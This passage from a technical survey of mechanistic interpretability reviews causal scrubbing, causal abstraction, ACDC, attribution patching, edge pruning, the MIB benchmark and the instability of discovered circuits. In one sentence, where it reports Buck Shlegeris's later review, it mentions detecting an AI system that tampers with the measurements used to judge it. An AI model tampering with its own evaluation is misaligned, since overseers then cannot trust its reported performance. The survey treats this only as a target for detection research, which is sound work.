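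The standard account recovered only 35%. This didn't surprise the team, and some of the researchers who had written about induction heads earlier also guessed roughly right when the team described the experiment to them. The separate tests had already shown errors in every part of the account, especially the part about queries, and scrubbing all three parts together lowered the score further.

The team preferred revision 4 to revision 3, even though revision 4 scored lower, because it describes what three of the heads contribute, whereas revision 3 leaves four heads intact without explaining their contribution. A further revision, which treats certain punctuation and short words as special cases, brought the score to 89%. In all these hypotheses except the last, the nodes of I only pass on what they receive, so the experiment tests which paths carry the necessary information and much less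 of what the heads do with it.

The team refined the hypotheses "using the scrubbed expectation as a guide". Redwood Research presents this as a strength of the method. Because the tests follow automatically from the hypothesis, researchers can run them "in the inner loop" of their work and tell at once whether a change has helped. One reply to the main post describes using scrubbing to find circuits in the first place, by resampling each node, keeping those whose replacement hurts performance most, and then repeating the search among the nodes that feed into them.

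The 86% is therefore a score the team had been trying to raise. Each passage also had the same substitute in every experiment, which makes the hypotheses easier to compare, but the companion post gives no score on passages that weren't used in the revisions. Overfitting to particular passages probably explains little of the improvement, since the team made only a handful of changes and most of them raised the score by more than ten points. A more serious possibility is that some false hypotheses also score well, in which case testing on new passages would not help.

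### How a false hypothesis can score well

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they make the same inputs interchangeable. Strongly correlated features are nearly as hard to distinguish. In an earlier version of the first claim about the parenthesis checker, heads 1.0 and 2.0 compared only the counts and did not check the first parenthesis. That version still recovered 88%, and the score gave no sign that the check was missing.

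Omitting a component from the hypothesis can even raise the score. If a hypothesis about the IOI circuit leaves out the negative name movers, the algorithm replaces their outputs with values from unrelated prompts, and they no longer reduce the model's preference for the right answer. This gain can offset the loss from omitting a helpful component, so an explanation that lacks both a helpful and a harmful component may look complete.

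Drawing inputs independently can also raise the score. One version of the claim about head 2.1 recovered 77%. When the team made it more specific by dividing the head's input into several terms and drawing each from a different sequence, the score rose to 84%. In the intact network, those terms together can indicate that a sequence is unbalanced, and mixing terms from several sequences weakens that signal. The team concluded that the improvement was unjustified.

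A made-up game shows how far this can go. A model has to guess one bit of a scrambled number that it cannot unscramble. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Passing always earns 0. The model follows the best strategy, guessing in easy rounds and passing in hard ones, and averages 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common. Causal scrubbing is then used to test the false hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in every hard round. When the answer to a hard round is 1, the algorithm may use the model's output from any round where the hypothesis predicts a 1. Half of these are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess 1. Because the false hypothesis supplies the correct answers, the scrubbed model answers half of the hard rounds, always correctly, and averages about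 2.6 points per round.

In other cases, a hypothesis passes without being tested. The algorithm swaps activations only between inputs that have exactly the same value at a node of I. If that value is a continuous quantity, or a property that only one text in the dataset has, there may be no other input to swap in.

Redwood Research suggests adding an adversary, who may make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If a hypothesis about the IOI task omitted the negative name movers, the adversary would add them and the score would drop. In the parenthesis example, the adversary would require the separated terms to come from one sequence, which brings the score back to 77%. A hypothesis passes if no addition changes the score much. The idea draws on work on heuristic explanations, which treats an explanation as an argument that later arguments can overturn. An adversary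 would make checking more reliable, but would have to find the mechanisms that the first researcher missed, which is itself a way of proposing explanations. The team also had no general way to combine two hypotheses that redraw the network's graph in incompatible ways.

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method without an adversary on artificial graphs whose correct explanations they knew. They found that it could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but had limitations.

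### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing tests only swaps that should make no difference. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied to neural networks since 2020, also tests swaps that should change the output. In the three-number network, the answer for (2, 1, 7) is "false" because neither of the first two numbers exceeds 3. The experimenter replaces A's output with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), and makes the same change in the interpretation. The interpretation now yields "true", and the network should too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because 2 and 8 lie on different sides of 3. In causal abstraction, the share of such experiments in which the network and the interpretation agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

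A commenter asked Redwood Research whether causal scrubbing could include tests of this kind. Redwood replied that it might, but that such swaps could put the network into states it never reaches in normal use, so even a correct hypothesis could fail.

Erik Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev (2023) compared causal scrubbing with causal abstraction and found that each accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. If every node of I retains the whole input, causal scrubbing permits no swaps and always accepts the hypothesis, while causal abstraction can reject it. But causal scrubbing gives each path its own input, so it can create combinations of activations that ordinary interchange interventions can't. In practice, both methods compare only final outputs, so a hypothesis can include invented steps as long as they don't affect the answer. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling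 and colleagues (2025) treat causal scrubbing, path patching and circuit analysis as special cases of a single theory.

People still have to supply the hypotheses. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since researchers who test the wrong ones may miss the actual structure. Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* describes automating part of the work. The group wrote down four ways in which Alpaca, a language model, might decide whether an amount lies between two prices. A training procedure then searched the network's activations for the best match to the variables in each candidate. The group measured interchange intervention accuracy on held-out prompts, which guards against matches that fit only the training data.

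### Scores and downstream tasks

A few months after the posts appeared, one author wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew what the percentages meant. A score of 50% could mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but lacks some minor details. Scores around 95% would have been reassuring. The lower scores suggested that the explanations were partially correct, but it was unclear how useful a partially correct explanation is.

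The same author proposed optimizing the score while searching for explanations, but judging the results on a downstream task. For example, researchers could use an explanation to construct adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the network fail) or to tell apart different mechanisms that the network uses. Language model developers already do something similar when they train a model to predict web text, then judge it largely by how well it writes.

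Under this proposal, researchers could revise an explanation as often as they liked without weakening the evidence for it. For instance, the Redwood team could have used revision 4 to write passages on which the model should fail to continue a repeated name, then counted how often it failed. Success would not have depended on any choice about resampling, but it would have supported only the parts of the explanation needed to write the passages. Even a correct explanation could fail the test if the task were hard enough.

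Buck Shlegeris, one of the post's authors, judged in a later review that its core contribution was "negative results about interpretability". The experiments had shown that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people described, and the scores on the IOI circuit were mediocre. Redwood Research gave up interpretability research a few months later, and Shlegeris was glad it did. He still considered causal scrubbing by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. But he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models, so he thought measuring faithfulness mattered little. He recommended judging methods by downstream tasks instead, such as detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements used to judge it. He suggested that few others had adopted causal scrubbing because it is somewhat tedious to implement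 and makes researchers' explanations look bad.

One reply agreed about the measure but pointed to successes on toy models. Its author had run a causal scrubbing test on a published explanation of a network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), and the explanation held up well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Since some explanations can pass, the low scores elsewhere are not simply due to an impossible test. These results don't contradict Shlegeris's doubts about larger networks. Another commenter worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a circuit.

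Thomas Kwa asked whether this pessimism extended to small, unlabelled circuits, such as those found by ACDC, an automated search method that causal scrubbing helped inspire. Someone replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand. The respondent had no strong opinion about unlabelled circuits, but expected the prospects to depend on the network's architecture and on how small the circuit has to be.

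## ACDC and later methods of automated circuit search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) finds the small, unlabelled circuits that Kwa asked about. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automate one step of circuit tracing, the many patching experiments used to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. People still set up the task and interpret the components that remain.

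### Deleting edges one at a time

The search begins with the whole graph as the candidate circuit, H. It moves through the components from the output back to the input, and at each component it tries the incoming edges in turn. To try an edge, it patches in the value from a counterfactual prompt and compares the resulting predictions with those of the full network, G. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and equals 0 when they match. ACDC deletes the edge permanently if

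KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise the edge stays. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

The toy network that outputs max(A, B) + D shows what the rule does with a spare part. Its output is a single number, so the distance from the full output of 4 can replace the KL divergence. With τ = 0.5 and the order A, B, D, the search goes as follows:

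| Edge tried | Components still running | Output | Rise in distance from 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | B, D | 4 | 0 | delete |
| from B | D | 1 | 3 | keep |
| from D | B | 3 | 1 | keep |

ACDC returns {B, D} if it tries A before B, and {A, D} otherwise. Both circuits are faithful but incomplete. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with an OR gate, and ACDC again deleted the first input it tried and kept the other. The order also mattered in a real model, where they got better circuits on a task about induction heads by trying the heads of each layer in ascending order.

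ACDC compares only the rise in divergence from each deletion with the threshold τ, so small rises can add up to a total of almost nτ after n deletions. With 30,000 deletions and a threshold of 0.01, that limit is 300, which is far too high to be a useful guarantee. Researchers therefore have to measure the finished circuit's divergence, and they usually try many thresholds.

Conmy and colleagues describe each deletion as a causal scrubbing test of a very simple hypothesis, in which some paths matter completely and the rest do not matter at all. The search runs thousands of these tests, and each takes little work because the hypothesis does not specify what any component computes.

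### The Greater-Than circuit

ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with "18" or a higher number. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already traced a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

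The hand-made circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version. ACDC found about a quarter of them and added no others. On the IOI task, a run with 50 prompts from one template kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but it missed the negative name movers. Those appeared only at a much lower threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained heads absent from the published one. When the search used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, it did not find the negative name movers at any threshold.

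The IOI run treated each head as a single node and took eight minutes on one A100, a processor common in AI research. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. ACDC reruns the network for every edge it tests, so its running time grows with the number of edges, which grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using calculus. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Let e be what an edge carries on the original prompt, e′ what it carries on the counterfactual prompt, and m the metric. The estimated effect of patching the edge is

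attribution score = (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

The derivative measures how fast the metric changes with a tiny change in e, and the formula assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to e′. One forward pass on each prompt gives e and e′ for every edge, and one backward pass gives every derivative. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps as many of the top ones as they want.

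EAP's straight-line assumption is often poor. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with the measured effects of patching each edge in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the scores were typically about twice as large as the measured effects. Even so, EAP matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. It is also fast enough to be useful as a first pass. Running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than running EAP alone.

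EAP fails completely where the metric is flat. One way to build an OR gate is

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

When x and y are both 1, the output is 1, and lowering either input slightly does not change it. Both derivatives are 0, so both edges score 0 and EAP drops the whole gate, whereas ACDC would keep one edge. EAP also needs a metric other than the KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its derivative there is 0 and every edge would score 0.

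Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce the problem with a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the derivative over five blends of the two prompts. If x and y in the OR gate rise together from 0 to 1, the derivative is 1 at blends of 0.2 and 0.4, and 0 at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.4, so both inputs get a nonzero score. EAP-IG needs about five times as many derivatives as EAP and can use the KL divergence.

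Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet *are*"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the essential edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on actual patching soon passed 0.8. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which would account for some of the curvature that a linear approximation misses.

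### Search as optimization

ACDC and EAP both judge edges one at a time. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead adjusts all the edges together. Each edge gets a dial z between 0 and 1 and carries a mixture of its original and counterfactual values:

z · e + (1 − z) · e′

The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, adjusts the dials to keep the KL divergence low while a penalty pushes most dials towards 0. At the end, each dial is rounded to 0 or 1.

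The experimenters compared the three methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates, using circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges. They tested the circuits on held-out prompts, whereas earlier studies had used the same prompts to find and test circuits.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 search prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 search prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | |
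| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

A divergence of 0.69 corresponds to choosing between the two names at random, so only edge pruning did better than chance. On simpler tasks, including IOI with a single template, the methods differed much less at moderate circuit sizes. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

Edge pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges and is over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small. On a task about evaluating true-or-false expressions, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model, and matched the full model's answer on 90% of prompts. Edge pruning is much slower than EAP on small sets of prompts, and it needs more memory because it must store each component's output separately. Chen and colleagues point out that the starting positions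 of the dials can also determine which branch of an OR gate survives.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) groups most later methods into two families, attribution and mask learning. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, lists 13 search algorithms. Researchers therefore need a way to tell which algorithms find better circuits.

### Agreement with hand-made circuits

Conmy and colleagues treated circuit search as classifying each edge as inside or outside the published circuit. Loosening the threshold makes a method find more of the published edges but also include more of the others. The area under the curve that plots the share of published edges found against the share of other edges included is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing.

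| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 |

The 68-edge Greater-Than circuit came from a run that used the task's own metric. Across all thresholds, that setting did no better than guessing, though Conmy and colleagues drew the curves conservatively, which lowers the areas under them somewhat. A single good run can therefore mislead readers about how well a method performs when nobody knows the right threshold.

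The published circuits used as the standard are also unreliable, and a method that corrects one loses points for doing so. To turn the IOI circuit into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds. This gave 1,041 edges, but Wang and colleagues had not shown that each of these connections matters. On the Python task, ACDC left out two heads that the original researchers had included, and neither turned out to be relevant on those prompts. ACDC also included a head that the researchers had added later to improve performance.

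Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits shared most of their components with hand-made ones but were often unfaithful, so they recommend measuring faithfulness separately from overlap. Overlap counts every component equally, but a circuit can fail because one edge is missing.

### Circuits known in advance

Researchers can avoid hand-made standards by building networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr programs. One computes the proportion of "x" characters and was later examined by Miller and colleagues, and the other reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but with resampling the areas under the curve were only 0.68 and 0.20. The team also had to scramble the token positions in the counterfactual inputs to reveal components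 that depend on position alone. A known circuit is therefore a fair standard only for searches whose ablation can reveal all of its edges.

Compiled networks look quite different from trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits. On these, ACDC was substantially better than Subnetwork Probing, an earlier mask-learning method, and statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Failure on InterpBench is a strong reason to distrust a method. Success is only weak evidence that the method will work on a real language model, because each InterpBench network runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model handles many tasks with the same components.

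Conmy and colleagues also tested the methods on networks with no circuit to find. They shuffled the weights of a trained model, which destroyed its abilities but preserved many of its statistics, and used each method to look for a subnetwork that reproduced the original model's behaviour. All the methods did worse than on the trained model. Subnetwork Probing and a method that ranks heads by gradients still made some progress, particularly with zero ablation, which suggests they are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

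### The MIB benchmark

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses real language models and does not require a known circuit. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Four of the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth, specially trained model contains a known IOI circuit.

MIB has two summary scores because researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding circuits that do the task well and finding circuits that behave like the full model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures the first as the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures the second as the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit that leaves out harmful components can do the task better than the full model,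 which raises both its CPR and its CMD.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition on MIB in which three teams entered eight methods. One team got the best CPR results by averaging the scores of several search methods. Another team, whose method is described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. It chose among the rest by integer programming, which looks for the best combination of edges instead of picking them greedily, and did especially well on CMD. The table shows some of the results on the private test set. Higher is better in the first column of numbers, and lower is better in the others.

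| Method | Known IOI circuit (area under the curve) | IOI, GPT-2 (CMD) | Multiple choice, Llama (CMD) | Hard science questions, Llama (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
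| Nikankin and colleagues | – | 0.02 | 0.45 | – |

No method performs best on every task. The entry by Nikankin and colleagues is the best of these on IOI but, apart from random scores, by far the worst on multiple choice. Plain EAP beats both versions of EAP-IG on the two harder Llama tasks.

The near-perfect IOI scores are also less impressive than they look, because CMD gives most of its weight to large circuits. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance with up to 2% of the edges and all of it with 5% or more, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as EAP's. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, nearly ten times the size of ACDC's Greater-Than circuit. A method could therefore score 0.03 without finding any circuit small enough for a person to study.

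CPR has the opposite problem of rewarding circuits that exaggerate the behaviour. The winning entry scored 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, so on average across sizes, its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the model did.

### Redundant components

Removing only one branch of an OR gate has no effect, so estimating each edge's effect more accurately does not solve the problem of redundancy. Chen and colleagues search by both removing and restoring edges, then classify each edge by which search finds it. Edges found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute separately.

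In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates tended to join heads with different functions. The combined search found circuits about as faithful as same-sized circuits found by removal alone, and taking its circuits out of the model hurt performance on the task more.

The sorting rule can mislabel components when the removal search is greedy. In the toy network, ACDC keeps {B, D} and the restoration search finds all three components. B appears in both lists, so the rule labels it as part of an ADDER gate and leaves A as an OR gate with one input. The combined circuit still contains every component, but the labels are wrong. The rule also assumes that the two searches return circuits of similar size, and it does not cover other kinds of gate, such as one that responds when exactly one input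 is active.

In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues patched the IOI circuit's name movers as a group. The measured effect was only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup name movers, because the backups made up for the loss. When they prevented this by holding components downstream of the patched heads at their original values, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16, while the backups' fell to 0.60. They call the components held in place witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation.

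Their search method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads. It draws sets at random, patches each one, and raises the probability of drawing heads from the sets that do the most damage when patched. The sets start large, so that a head and its backup are often patched together, and shrink as the search continues. In the toy network, patching A and B together lowers the output from 4 to 1, an effect that no test of a single component would show.

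Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in each of three models. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the loss of performance when the circuit is patched, and "net", which is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. All three scores give extra weight to small circuits and have a maximum of 1.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
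| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

(The last three methods rank heads by signed scores, which worked better than ignoring the sign.)

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats patching heads one at a time, which is supposed to miss interactions. The tuned version does better, but the team chose its settings using the same scores it reports in the table. Starting with large sets and shrinking them helped on all three models. Witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama when the team held every eligible component in place, and on Qwen3 they improved only the net score. The IOI example shows convincingly that single-head scores can mislead, but JuntaLearner has so far brought only a small gain. Its clearest practical advantage is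 speed on large models. On Llama's slowest task, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for patching every head.

### Making the model easier to search

Researchers can also change the network instead of the search method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which leaves far fewer paths to search. They pruned these models to isolate the part responsible for each of several simple tasks, and the remaining circuits were often small enough to read connection by connection.

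Forcing more weights to zero made the models less capable at a given size. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the team struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A circuit in a sparse model explains that model, and an ordinary dense model with the same abilities may work differently. The team reported early results on linking sparse models to existing dense ones. Sparsity makes candidate circuits easier to find and interpret, but the researchers still used ablation to prune and test them.

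### The same score for search and test

ACDC's deletion rule and the usual faithfulness test both measure the circuit's divergence from the full network. The search starts with the full network, where this divergence is 0, so the finished circuit's divergence is the sum of the rises that the search accepted. Measuring it again on the same prompts adds no information. Edge pruning minimises this divergence directly, and *MechRL* trains a program to delete edges with faithfulness as its reward.

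This is not a flaw if a circuit is defined as a small subgraph that reproduces the behaviour under a given ablation, because the score then shows whether the search has succeeded. It becomes a problem when researchers treat the score as evidence for the stronger claim that the network normally uses those parts.

New prompts can expose a circuit that fits accidents of the original prompts, but in the toy network {B, D} would pass on any number of new prompts on which A and B agree. The MIB results suggest that the choice of ablation matters too. The benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, on private prompts. In all eleven combinations of model and task, EAP had a better CMD when its search also used counterfactual ablation than when it used mean ablation. On the model with a known circuit, where the score depends only on finding the right edges, mean ablation did better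 (0.78 against 0.73). The gap is modest and comes from a single small model, but it fits the suspicion that part of a method's advantage comes from searching with the ablation used in the test.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution is trained by patching everything outside the circuit, as in a faithfulness test, while JuntaLearner is trained by patching the circuit itself. In fifteen comparisons using JuntaLearner's default settings, Matryoshka Attribution was more faithful in eight, while JuntaLearner did better on kill in twelve and on net in thirteen. The researchers attribute these differences to what each method was trained to do.

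*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measures how often the faithfulness score picks the wrong candidate. The experimenters took pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method, and checked which performed better on held-out behaviour. Under resampling, the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. The rate was highest for EAP-IG and lowest for an edge-based version of Subnetwork Probing. Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, so faithfulness is a useful guide. But in the misranked pairs, the search had already found a better circuit, and the score gave researchers a reason to reject it.

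In an early application of ACDC, Chris Mathwin and colleagues found a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose "he" or "she" after a name. The circuit implied that certain heads should attend to the name and others to the word "is". The team checked this by running the model with nothing ablated, and the heads did attend to those words. The search had not optimized for these attention patterns, so the check was a real test of the proposal. It was possible only because people had first worked out what the heads were supposed to do.

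## Repeating the search on new prompts

Researchers can check a search method without knowing the right circuit by repeating the search on different prompts. If the edges it finds reflect how the model does the task, the second search should return roughly the same edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tried this and often got a different circuit. They explain this by treating a circuit as a statistical estimate calculated from one sample of prompts.

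### How small changes in scores change the circuit

Most automated methods score every edge on each prompt, average the scores, and apply a selection rule, such as keeping the 500 highest. Let s(e, x) be the effect of patching edge e on prompt x. Researchers want the average of s over all possible prompts for the task, but they can only estimate it from the n prompts they have:

estimated score of e = (s(e, x₁) + … + s(e, xₙ)) / n

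circuit = selection rule applied to all the estimated scores

The estimates shift a little from one dataset to the next, and the selection rule can turn a small shift into a large change in the circuit's structure. For example, if a model has five edges and the rule keeps the top three, a small shift in the estimates can change which three it keeps.

| Edge | Score, first sample | Score, second sample |
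|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| b | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| d | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| e | 0.48 | 0.50 |

No score changes by more than 0.02, yet the first sample gives the circuit {a, b, c} and the second gives {a, d, e}. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one:

J = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

Here it is 1/5, or 0.2. The score ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits of equal size that share two thirds of their edges score only 0.5.

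Méloux and colleagues patched edges one at a time in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's true effect across prompts was often about half the mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to an effect that already varies. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over a thousand prompts should still reduce the error to about 3% of the mean. Strong edges are then fairly unlikely to drop out of the circuit, and most of the instability should come from edges near the cutoff.

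### Resampling, rewording and changed settings

The team used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They changed the prompts in three ways and compared the resulting circuits. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
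|---|---|---|
| Resample the same dataset with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate new datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling had the largest effect, which is odd because it imitates drawing a fresh dataset, and a fresh dataset has its own sampling noise. The rows also average over different sets of tasks, because the team had no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. The table therefore gives stronger evidence that circuits vary than about which change matters most.

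Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also note that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally correct, because more prompts or better estimates might reduce it.

Changing the search settings while keeping the data fixed had larger effects. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven settings gave circuits with an error of 19% or 20%, but one of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.09 with the median circuit. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.07, but the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are weak evidence of how much working circuits vary.

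In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of settings on IOI in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers are responsible for the behaviour and how many components are involved, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two statements chosen at random differed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the second most common to a few components, mainly in late layers. Using the same sample of prompts throughout lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while using the same metric lowered it to 59%.

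The median Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.04, largely because their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. The index cannot exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger. Based on Mahale's counts, 47% of the pairs could not have scored above 0.04 whichever edges they contained. A fairer comparison uses circuits of the same size and considers only whether they point to early, middle or late layers. By that measure, the circuits still disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

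### Keeping the edges that recur

One response is to report only the edges that survive many settings. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) starts from an attribution graph, which maps how learned features influence one another on a single prompt, and prunes it with several combinations of thresholds. Edges that survive every combination form the core, those that survive at least half but not all are possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise. The combinations must not be nested, because if each stricter one kept a subset of the edges a looser one kept, the core would be the strictest circuit and the other runs would add nothing.

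In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges kept under at least one setting. Parekh patched in the core's features from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The average shift over 20 prompts was 19.4. Patching every feature kept under at least one setting gave a shift of 34.2. Patching the same number of similarly influential features from outside the core gave 1.6.

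This is good evidence that the core matters on those prompts, but the method varies only the thresholds. Every version comes from the same graph of the same prompt, so a mistake in the graph can appear in all of them. *CIRCUS* also does not ensure that the circuit stays the same when the prompts change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this with a method intended to guarantee that a circuit's structure does not change under limited changes to the dataset.

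### CEAP, a more stable score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the variation under resampling to EAP-IG's formula. EAP-IG multiplies its average gradient by the total change in what the edge carries. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), instead multiplies the gradient at each step between the two prompts by the change during that step. With aₖ for the edge's value and gₖ for the gradient at step k of K:

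EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

EAP-IG and CEAP give different scores when an edge's value changes unevenly. Suppose edge P goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second. The metric rises by 2 for each unit up to 0.9 and then stays flat, so P contributes 1.8. CEAP gives P this score, but EAP-IG averages the gradients 2 and 0 and gives it a score of 1. Edge Q rises evenly from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 1.2, and both methods correctly score it 1.2. EAP-IG therefore ranks Q above P, even though P contributes more. Wu and colleagues prove that the exact form of CEAP's score never reverses the order in this way when the output is a sum of separate contributions.

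One test of stability compared CEAP with EAP-IG in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, the test used four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, and compared all six pairs of resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another as much as EAP-IG's did or more, and were about equally faithful.

Miller and colleagues found enormous faithfulness scores on some individual prompts. The full model's output barely changes between the original and the counterfactual on those prompts, so the score's denominator is close to zero. A circuit can therefore score very badly even when its logits are close to the model's. Wu and colleagues consider this kind of variation mostly harmless.

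### One task, several mechanisms

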